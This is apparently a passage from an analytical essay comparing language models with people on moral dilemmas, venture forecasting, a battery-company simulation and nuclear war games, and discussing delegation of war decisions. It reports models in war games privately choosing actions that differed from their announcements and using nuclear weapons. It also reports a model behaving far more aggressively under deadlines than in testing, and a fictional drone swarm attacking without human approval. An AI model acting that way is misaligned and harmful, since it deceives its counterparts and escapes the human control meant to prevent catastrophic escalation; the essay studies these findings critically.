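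The two studies don't necessarily conflict. For the 2026 study, the researchers favoured cases that scored highest on a dictionary of morally charged words, whereas in 2025 they had removed such words from the new dilemmas. The newer models may be better at noticing what matters, but the 2026 cases also made this easier.

Models' moral reasoning can also be judged against checklists written by philosophers. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a checklist of points that a good analysis should make. Strong models' open-ended answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the checklists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this comparison was unfair because the models wrote analyses while the philosophers wrote checklists. When they asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' checklists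 covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After language models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

So language models probably know most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant to these dilemmas. But a language model did the marking, and the revised test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on it, and four other small models wrote checklists that covered 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has asked people to write the analyses, so we don't know whether a score of 60 per cent is above or below human level. Particularists would add that a list of relevant considerations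 is only a start, since the skill is in seeing how each one counts in a particular case.

### Changes that should make no difference

Someone who responds to the relevant reasons should reach the same verdict when only the wording changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, but the people did not. A model with this bias could answer "no" whether a nurse asks if she should report a colleague or if she should keep quiet.

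Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to smaller changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand up. Their criticism applies equally to findings that models agree with people and findings that they disagree.

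In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. When the choice had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30 per cent less likely on average to choose the moral option. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour. The researchers didn't test people, but they cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful.

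Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, compared seven models with human annotators. They added an emotion to first-person accounts of everyday behaviour, such as joy or remorse at buying a pedigree puppy. Positive emotions raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the behaviour was by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. In up to 20 per cent of comparisons, the emotion led a model to rate an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one. Larger models' ratings shifted less, and human annotators' ratings did not shift systematically.

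Emotions may sometimes be relevant. Remorse tended to raise the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, and people often do think better of someone who regrets what she did. But the task was to rate the behaviour, and human raters separated the behaviour from the person better than the models did.

### Whether models rank wrongs consistently

Larger models resisted distractions better, but they may still lack a stable view of which wrongs are worse. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes giving acceptable answers from having the capacity to give them for appropriate reasons, and proposes testing that capacity by the structure of a model's answers instead of their agreement with people. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, checking whether models' judgements about which wrongs are worse meet the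 utility theorem's condition of transitivity, which rules out cycles.

Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, to judge which of two wrongs was worse for every pair drawn from seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, giving 12 sets of judgements per model and 60 in all. In 36 sets, the answers to which the model gave the higher probability formed a consistent ranking. Random choices across the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But when the researchers required a model to give at least 90 per cent probability to the answer that fitted its ranking, only eight sets passed.

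Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. A ranking counted as changed even if only two neighbouring wrongs swapped places, but some changes were much bigger. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, then as the second least bad when the options were reversed. A consistent ranking can even come from a bias towards one position. If the wrongs always appear in the same order, a model that picks whichever comes first will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and it will produce the opposite ranking when the order is reversed.

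Averaging a model's answers can hide the effect of the order in which the options appear. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models ranked the wrongs neatly, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. But if a model gives a 90 per cent probability that betrayal is worse than disobedience when betrayal comes first, and 20 per cent when it comes second, the average is 55 per cent. That looks like a mild opinion about betrayal, although the model is mostly responding to the order. Many reports that language models share people's moral priorities are based on averages.

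Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and read each judgement from the probabilities for the first word or symbol of the answer. Their results therefore describe snap judgements, and the same models might be steadier with reasoning switched on. They also did not give the same test to a new group of people, whose moral answers can change with the order too.

### Telling judgement from imitation

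Even a model whose judgements always matched people's might only be predicting what they would say. Kilov and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to maths questions. If most people wrongly think that division always makes a number smaller, the system will give the same wrong answer.

*A moral Turing test* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between models and people. People are more willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save several than to push someone in front of it for the same purpose, and two old GPT-3.5 models shared this pattern. Their answers can't show whether they had picked up a relevant distinction or copied a human mistake, because that depends on whether pushing someone really is worse.

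A tester can learn more from cases in which common opinion changes on reflection. Suppose people give quick verdicts on 100 new cases, and a deliberative poll then reverses the majority's verdict on 30. A model that imitates quick opinion will agree with the considered verdicts in 70 cases. One that agrees in 85 must have sided with the considered verdict in at least 15 of the 30, before anyone had told it what the verdict was. (This assumes that considered opinion is the better guide.)

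The cases need to be new, because a model may have been trained on careful opinions as well as hasty ones. A tester could write them about a technology or institution that did not exist when the model was trained, and prepare several versions of each. As in Semler's example of dividing money, one version would change a fact that matters, and another would change only the names and the order of the options. A third would add a fact that reverses the force of an earlier one, as the theft did for the borrowed book. The second version would reveal a bias towards certain words or positions, and a model that had learned only a list of things that usually matter would tend to fail the third. People should judge the same cases, since they will make some of these mistakes too. None of the studies above combines all of this.

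A model that passed could still be extending common opinion by analogy with old cases. To rule that out, researchers could train a model only on writings from a society that accepted slavery, leaving out every argument against it. If the model objected to slavery because of what those writings said about cruelty and fairness towards other people, it could not be repeating its sources' opinion. Few free people in such societies reached that objection, so a model that failed would be no worse than most of them.

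## How models and people compare on strategic decisions

Tests of moral judgement have to allow for disagreement about the right answer. Researchers who test strategic judgement mostly avoid this problem by fixing the aim in advance, such as by asking which of two new products will raise more money. These tests measure how well a model or a person pursues an aim that someone else has chosen. A few studies leave the aim open, as it usually is for a board or a government. Their results are harder to interpret, because a model that disagrees with the experts may have misjudged the consequences or weighted the aims differently.

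### The Kickstarter tournament

In late 2025 three business professors, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, tested whether language models can predict which new ventures will succeed. A model's training data may include the outcomes of older ventures, so they used 30 live projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products still in development. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, explains that all 30 launched after the models' training data ended. All forecasts were made before the fundraising closed.

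Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how often each one won. A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons, doing three each, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. They all worked from summaries of about 500 words, which left out the project's name, the money it had raised so far and its backers' comments.

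The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final order of funds raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a random order. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and picked the winner in nearly four out of five comparisons. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. According to Smelser, the best human result was three correct comparisons out of five.

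Adding people to the best model did not help. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a score of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. But the researchers combined rankings that the investor and the model produced separately. A manager who could question the model, or tell it something the summary left out, might do better than either alone, but the tournament did not test that.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and three investors are too few to say much about investors in general. The gap of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor is large but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Gemini was also the best of about twenty models, so its lead is probably partly luck. Even so, several other models scored above 0.6, and broadly the same models did well on a second set of 26 projects, though no people took part in that test.

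The comparison also slightly favoured the models. A model's ranking pooled 58 verdicts on each project, which evens out mistakes, whereas each investor sorted the projects only once. The managers' ranking pooled as many verdicts, but from hundreds of people with different tastes.

Funds raised is a clear target, but a gadget can raise a lot of money and still arrive late, break or never make a profit. Even if money is the only aim, somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so an investor who can back only five mainly needs to find the few big ones. The managers' top five raised 85 per cent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's choices, although the best investor ranked the whole list more accurately.

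NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* suggests, based on better forecasts, that AI decision-making may already surpass human judgement. But the tournament required no judgement from the contestants in the economists' sense, because the researchers had already decided that more money was better. Csaszar is more cautious. According to Smelser, he says that strategy has not had an equivalent of Deep Blue's victory at chess and has no recognised champion for a machine to beat.

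### Business plans and guessing games

Rating business plans is another task with a set question, but studies have mostly tested whether models agree with experts, not whether they are right. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes several such studies. Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 60 start-up business models and had groups of language models compare them in pairs. Individual verdicts were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human strategy experts. The results were similar for 60 real plans from a university competition. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim) found that ratings from an older model, GPT-3.5, correlated at 0.52 with those of expert judges.

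These results suggest that models have learned much of what experts look for, but they don't show that experts look for the right things. For example, a model that perfectly copied the weakest investor in the Kickstarter tournament would have scored only 0.04.

A persuasive write-up isn't good evidence of a sound decision either. Allen and McDonald also describe a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants using GPT-4 on one complicated case were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those working without it, although graders gave their write-ups higher marks. Moor wanted testers to rely on justifications where they can't mark decisions right or wrong. This case had a right answer, so the justifications could be checked against it, and the group with the higher-rated ones was wrong more often.

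*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic decision-making as acting to achieve a specified goal, and tests it with records of a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the players chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. But if they all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to zero. Most people stop after a step or two, so a player has to guess how far the others will go. A general trying to outwit an enemy needs the same skill, but he also has to decide what a victory is worth, which this game doesn't require because the goal is given.

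### The objection that strategy needs new theories

Some scholars think tests like these miss the most important part of strategy. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that AI is "largely backward-looking and imitative" because it works out what is probable from existing data. They say people can form a theory about something that has never happened and then act to bring it about.

Their main example is powered flight. In the 1890s the record consisted mostly of failures, and eminent scientists doubted that a heavier-than-air machine would ever carry people. A system that learned from this record would have predicted more failures. The Wright brothers thought flight was possible, divided it into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. They used their theory to decide which data to collect, and those data didn't exist until they ran the experiments.

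A new theory can also add an option. For example, a director might realise that the plant's machines could make a part for a product that nobody sells yet. Records of past closures would not suggest this, and a test that offers only closing or shrinking the plant gives nobody a chance to come up with it.

The best models did better than people at judging the Kickstarter projects, even though the projects were new and people can form theories. This is a possible objection to Felin and Holweg, who could answer that the projects were new examples of a familiar kind. Thousands of gadgets had already sought funding in the same way, and the results came within weeks. That answer seems right, so the tournament is evidence about judging other people's ideas but provides little evidence about coming up with them.

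Another reply is that most bold theories are wrong. Many inventors were as confident as the Wrights but failed. Suppose that 1,000 people have theories that go against the evidence and five of them are right. A machine that rejects every theory will be correct 99.5 per cent of the time. But if each theory costs 1 to try and each success pays 500, trying them all costs 1,000 and brings in 2,500, so the machine would miss a net gain of 1,500. If each success pays only 100, trying them all brings in just 500, and the machine would be right to reject them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much rare successes are worth, as well as on who can spot them.

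Training on old text also probably doesn't limit a system to old ideas, since people learn from the past as well. Models can propose explanations and suggest experiments to check them, and researchers can test whether these are as good as people's. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces a special issue of Strategy Science, accepts that AI has significant limitations, including in causal reasoning, but says it is evolving rapidly. It suggests asking separately what AI can do, what it could do and what it should do. On the first question, it says current models can produce strategic stories and options as plausible as those of experienced professionals. But plausibility is a weak test of a theory, and the Wrights' theory might have failed it.

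Felin and Holweg's objection is about invention and foresight more than values. For example, someone with a brilliant theory of flight still has to decide how many test pilots' deaths would be acceptable in pursuing it.

### A business simulation with no stated aim

Allen and McDonald wanted a test with more of the difficulties of real strategy, such as commitments that are hard to reverse and results that take years to appear. They used Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight years and never has enough money to research everything. An established battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue at first, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology brings in the rest, and its sales may grow quickly after several years of research.

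Each year the program sent the model the figures and market news that a student would see. The model replied with 14 numbers, covering prices, sales forecasts and research spending, and gave its reasons. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that the models could not recall published advice on how to win.

Nobody tells the player whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Allen and McDonald scaled three measures from the worst run to the best and weighted them equally: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year.

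The study compared 21 commercial models with 249 MBA students. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student, while several from early 2025, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, did better. But later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students. GPT-5 and some others made high profits but concentrated on the old battery. In one response GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on the new technology, because it would take too long and didn't suit what customers currently wanted.

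Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in handling uncertainty, and as a possible sign of the backward-looking habits that Felin and Holweg describe. But the scores also depend on the weights. Here are two invented companies, each scored from 0 to 1:

| | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Total with equal weights | Total if profit counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
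| Company A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Company B wins with equal weights, but Company A wins if profit matters most. A player who chose A's strategy may therefore have understood the market and cared more about profit. Similarly, a company that neglects the new technology is in a weak position at the end of the eighth year, but this is a mistake only if the player cares about later years.

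Different weightings of the three measures probably don't explain the whole gap. The simulation fires managers who make repeated losses or badly misjudge their sales, and it fired some of the recent models early, which is hard to defend on any weighting. In an easier version without firing, these models still favoured profit over growth. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and two similar models improved only slightly. They still did worse than the best earlier model did without that instruction, so they seem to have lacked some skill as well. Neither set of instructions said that the three measures counted equally. Telling the models this would show more clearly how much of the gap came from pursuing a different aim.

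The same instruction made o3-mini, the original winner, perform much worse. It invested so much in the new technology that it gave up the old one's profits, and it was fired in the simulation for its losses. A sensible manager told to "focus on the new technology" assumes that she shouldn't bankrupt the company to do it. The instruction didn't specify how much of the other aims to sacrifice, and o3-mini had done better when it balanced its aims itself.

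The students aren't an ideal comparison, as Allen and McDonald acknowledge. They were taking a course on how established companies deal with new technologies, so they had a good idea of what the exercise was about. They also did it at home, where nobody could check whether they had help.

### Models in simulated crises

War games leave more room for disagreement about aims, because players must weigh territory and reputation against the risk of catastrophe. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models tended to be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling the models that the human players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The same year, Juan-Pablo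 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games between newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

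The models played 21 games, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. In most cases these were tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, as opposed to strategic weapons aimed at the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
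|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Never (accidents took it there twice) |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rival de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. With one, it won 75 per cent and used nuclear weapons every time. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. The change in behaviour may be rational, since a player who is behind on the last turn has no time to recover. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

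The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Players lost no points for civilian deaths. One of the two leaders was also written as highly tolerant of risk and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that played him aggressively may have been playing him accurately. Payne had each model play both leaders, and the models still differed from one another in the same ways, which suggests that the differences came from the models. But no people played the game, so we can't tell how much of the violence came from the game. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons often under these rules.

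Payne assumes that the models were seeking security for their state, perhaps through power or territory, but says that this isn't explicit in the code. He still describes GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines as acting against its own strategic interests. This is true if its interest was winning, but he also suggests that its training, which probably rewarded harmless answers, gave it a different objective, in which avoiding escalation matters more than winning.

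A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and using nuclear weapons costs c in any game where it happens. GPT-5.2's restrained record is then worth −0.17c per game on average, and its aggressive record is worth 0.75 − c. The restrained one is better whenever c is more than about 0.9. So anyone who thinks that using nuclear weapons is at least as bad as winning is good should prefer the record with no wins. (This treats the two records as if they came from the same scenarios, which they didn't.)

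### Why a difference from experts may not be an error

Suppose a hostile navy has blockaded a port. A strike would reopen it but might start a wider war. Reopening the port without a wider war is worth 10, and negotiating, which keeps things as they are, is worth 0. A panel of experts and a model both put the chance of a wider war at 20 per cent. The experts value that outcome at −100, so for them a strike is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and they recommend negotiating. The model's answers imply a value of only −20, which makes a strike worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and it recommends striking.

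Suppose instead that the model also sets the harm of a war at 100 but puts the chance of one at 5 per cent. A strike is then worth 4.5, and the model again recommends striking. Someone who sees only the recommendations can't tell the two cases apart. Evidence from earlier blockades could show that the forecast in the second case was wrong. The first case involves no disputed forecast, only a disagreement about how bad a war would be compared with a closed port, and the experts' knowledge of navies doesn't make them authorities on that.

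Testers can distinguish forecasting errors from different priorities by asking for the probabilities as well as the choice. Payne's games recorded forecasts, and they suggest that GPT-5.2's restraint had both causes. It underestimated its rivals' aggression by an average of 43 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, which is an error whatever its goals were. But in some games it also stayed restrained after recognising that its rival was exploiting this, which looks more like a priority than a mistake.

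Experts are an uncertain standard. They disagree with one another, as the judges and underwriters in the studies of noise did, so a model may be closer to the average expert than another expert is. Because they know that nobody will die in the game, they may also be bolder or more careful than they would be in office. Strategic decisions also depend partly on forecasting, and the experts Tetlock studied weren't very good at it.

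A difference in priorities can still be a good reason not to use a model. A government wants advice that serves its own aims, so an adviser who cares much less than the government about avoiding war is unsuitable even if nobody can prove him wrong. To show that a model is unsuitable in this way, a tester has to compare its priorities with the government's own, because a panel of experts may not share them.

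### A study of how people and models choose aims

Researchers have mostly measured foresight so far. To test how participants choose between aims, they would have to take forecasting out of the task. They could give every participant the same file on a decision, such as whether to close a plant or accept a ceasefire, with the consequences of each option worked out. They would then change one figure at a time until the participant's choice changed. For example, if closing a plant would cut 800 more jobs than shrinking it, a director who would close it to save an extra 30 million, but not an extra 28 million, must value each of those jobs at between 35,000 and 37,500.

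The participants would be language models, people with experience of strategic decisions, and a random sample of the people affected, who would take part in a deliberative poll. The models and the experienced people would first make their own choices, then predict what the affected people would decide after their discussions. Collecting the choices and predictions separately would help avoid mistaking a good prediction of other people's views for a judgement about what to do.

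Half of the files would state the aim in full, for example by valuing each job at 40,000. A participant who can't apply a stated figure has trouble with instructions or arithmetic, so its choices in the other files would be weak evidence of its judgement. As in the tests of moral judgement, the researchers would also reverse the order of the options. They would add a deadline to some files without changing the consequences. If a model made more ruthless choices when a file mentioned a deadline, it would be responding to more than the consequences.

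Some files would leave an important consequence out of the main figures and mention it only in passing, such as what happens to the river if the plant closes. Participants could add aims to the list and propose options of their own. If people regularly brought up the river and models did not, that would support Smith's view that someone who cares about the town notices what is missing from the spreadsheet. If people proposed better options than models did, that would strengthen Felin and Holweg's case.

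The researchers would need to publish their scoring rules in advance and use more than one score, because agreement with the experienced managers would show only how closely a model resembles them. They could also report how often each participant contradicted itself, how far its choices were from the considered views of the people affected, and whether reviewers found mistakes in its reasons without knowing who had written them. Readers could then use or ignore the comparison with affected people's views, depending on whether they think considered attitudes make a value judgement correct.

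The study would have to be much bigger than those done so far. If a model truly agrees with considered opinion 70 per cent of the time, its score on 30 files could easily fall between 54 and 86 per cent. With 300 files, it would probably fall between 65 and 75 per cent.

The choices would still be imaginary, and people may decide differently when somebody will really lose a job. Researchers could therefore include some real decisions with smaller stakes. For example, a town with a flood relief fund could agree to divide part of it according to one resident's answer, chosen at random, so participants would know their answers might count.

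## Delegating strategic decisions in war, government and business

A study like that might show that a model chooses between aims as well as people do, without showing that anyone should let it decide. Moor makes this distinction between ability and power. Even if machines matched people, somebody would still have to settle who may give them power and who is accountable for the results.

It can make sense to give machines some power even if they make worse decisions than people. For example, a warship may have to shoot at an incoming missile before any officer can react, even if a person with ten minutes to think would aim better. A machine with worse judgement can also be a useful adviser if its mistakes differ from those of the people it advises.

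### Authority, responsibility and deciding for oneself

Some reasons for keeping power with people would hold however good machines became. A neighbour who is better with money than you can offer advice, but being right about your pension doesn't entitle her to move it. The philosopher David Estlund makes the same point about politics, where someone may know what a country should do without having any right to rule it. A good record therefore can't give a machine authority over people, though people can grant it that authority. You could sign a document that puts your neighbour in charge of your pension, and voters or shareholders could in principle do the same for a machine. This argument therefore bears more on who has to agree to the delegation than on whether it may happen at all. It also gives little reason to prefer a minister to a machine when a government attacks people abroad, since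 they have authorised neither.

People also want someone to answer for a decision that goes badly. A minister who starts a disastrous war can lose office, face an inquiry or go to prison, and knowing this may make her more careful. A program has no office or freedom to lose, so these penalties can't deter it. The law can provide some accountability without punishing anyone. It already makes dog owners and manufacturers pay for harm they never intended, and it could treat the owners of machines similarly. Blame is harder to assign, because a general who follows an approved procedure, using a system that hundreds of engineers built, may deserve very little of it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Putting someone's name on a decision doesn't make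 him meaningfully responsible for it unless he had the time, information and power to choose differently.

Chang defends the value of deciding for oneself with the example of parents who pick their child's career. Her argument applies fairly well to citizens debating what sort of country they want, but less well to strategic decisions as organisations usually make them. When a board of nine closes a plant with 900 workers, only the directors exercise their judgement, and the workers would have hardly less control over their own lives if a machine had made the decision. In war, giving a general the chance to develop his character does not justify anyone's death.

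### The cost of refusing a better decision-maker

Suppose officials decide when to evacuate towns threatened by floods, and their bad decisions cause 100 deaths a year. If a machine's decisions would cause 70, an official who insists on keeping the power to decide is accepting 30 extra deaths a year. She can't defend this by appealing to the value of running her own life, because the lives at stake are other people's. Similarly, a doctor may not refuse a good treatment on behalf of a patient, even though the patient may refuse it himself.

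The officials could reply that they will keep the power to decide but get advice from the machine. If they follow the advice nine times out of ten, and the cases where they ignore it are typical, they save about 27 of the 30 lives and can still take over when the machine breaks down. They might save all 30, or more, if the advice they ignored was mainly bad.

People may not be good at telling which advice is bad. Suppose a machine gets 900 decisions out of 1,000 right. A reviewer catches 60 of its 100 mistakes but also overrules 10 per cent of its good decisions, which adds 90 new mistakes. To do more good than harm, she would have to overrule fewer than 60 good decisions, or about 7 per cent. If the machine improves until it gets 980 right, and she still catches 60 per cent of its mistakes, that limit falls to about 1.2 per cent. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*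 (Hill, 2026) cites Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of experiments, which found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone, although this varied with the task.

The average may also hide a risk. A machine that runs every district can make the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas different officials make different mistakes. This is a reason to keep some independent judgement in the system, though a second machine of a different design might supply it as well as a person could.

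The case for delegating decisions to machines is easier to make for floods than for war. Everyone wants fewer flood deaths and anyone can count them, but there is no comparable way to count a government's mistaken decisions to go to war.

### Deciding whether to fight

Scholars call decisions to start a war or launch a strike *resort-to-force* decisions. Until recently, they paid these decisions much less attention than autonomous weapons and targeting, although AI could contribute at every stage, from spotting vehicles in a photograph to recommending a course of action.

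*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares AI that advises on war with encryption. A navy that encrypts its messages knows what it wants from the technology, and discovers that the encryption has failed when the enemy reads a message and acts on it. A government that consults AI about war may know only that it wants good advice. If it strikes first because the system interpreted troop movements as preparations for an attack, it will probably never learn whether the attack was coming. So the system lacks the record of decisions that Moor wanted to see before trusting a decision-maker. Presidents lack this record too, so its absence is no reason to prefer them to machines. A government could still check the system's forecasts in crises where the government didn't strike, but these would be the crises that looked least dangerous, and a system might do well in them and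 badly in the rest.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines two questions that seem especially suited to a machine. According to just war theory, a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. A more recent principle discourages limited force, such as a single air strike, when it is likely to escalate into open war. Both principles seem to require estimating a probability, and Renic admits that people have a dismal record of doing so. Those who go to war have always tended to overestimate their chances, and many experts in 2022 expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. States have also fought out of revenge, fear and frustration, which a machine does not feel.

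Renic still thinks optimism about AI is largely misplaced, because "success" has no fixed meaning and so cannot be given a probability. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, and Renic expects that an AI system would have confirmed this. The country then disintegrated, and slave markets eventually appeared on its coast. He argues that leaders need a *tragic sensibility*, an acceptance that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that unrestrained ambition is dangerous. He fears that treating war as a problem to optimise will destroy this sensibility.

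Renic's examples of leaders asking the wrong question include NATO's governments in Libya and the American officials in Vietnam who measured progress by counting enemy dead, and neither group used AI. A government could ask either a human or an AI adviser to forecast the state of a country five years after victory. Renic predicts that AI will make leaders less reflective, and he supports this with history and analogy rather than measurements. He may still be right, because a table of probabilities can seem to settle an argument, and a minister who distrusts it has to explain why. His proposal to build extra time into the process for weighing political, legal and moral considerations would be sensible even if no government used AI.

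### The "AI commander" problem

Renic writes about leaders who consult a machine before deciding. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson worries more about machines that end up making strategic decisions because they control enough of the process. He calls this the "AI commander" problem.

He illustrates it with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones receives a warning about an American aircraft carrier group. The drones are low on power and out of contact with their controllers, so the swarm itself gives the order to attack. The United States sends a bomber, whose AI co-pilot selects the weapons and timing, to hit a Chinese naval base. China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning. Each side thinks its own moves are limited and meant to calm things down, but neither can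 convince the other.

The story shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. It is useful mainly for showing where people handed the decision to machines. Somebody had allowed the drones to attack when they lost contact. That may have looked like a technical setting at the time, but it determined whether China would attack an American carrier. Goldfarb and Lindsay place targeting in a different class from strategy, but in this story a targeting task became a strategic decision within minutes.

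Johnson recommends thorough testing, clear protocols, narrower authority for AI systems and human approval of critical decisions. Drones that lose contact can't get that approval, so the protocol has to specify what they do then. Sending them home is the safest rule for avoiding an accidental war, but an enemy could then defeat the whole swarm by jamming its radio. This gives commanders a strong reason to let the drones continue without approval.

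### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the strategic decision that states have come closest to reserving for people. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American official, said that the United States, Britain and France had clearly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, and he invited China and Russia to do the same (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never*). That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the progress since 2024 modest and China's agreement a valuable first step.

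In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communication systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

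Three of the countries that voted no had therefore already promised something similar. They may not have changed their minds, because a promise about the decision to launch still lets a government automate the systems that inform that decision, and the resolution covers those systems too. The United States also dislikes international rules on AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection that a companion resolution risked leading to centralised global control of the technology.

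The latest opportunity to agree limits on AI in nuclear command came on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Eight days earlier, 김 (2026), in *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중*, had relayed a South China Morning Post report that such limits had become a main agenda item. The leaders' joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI or human control. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, add that the declaration set no date for the dialogue, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions.

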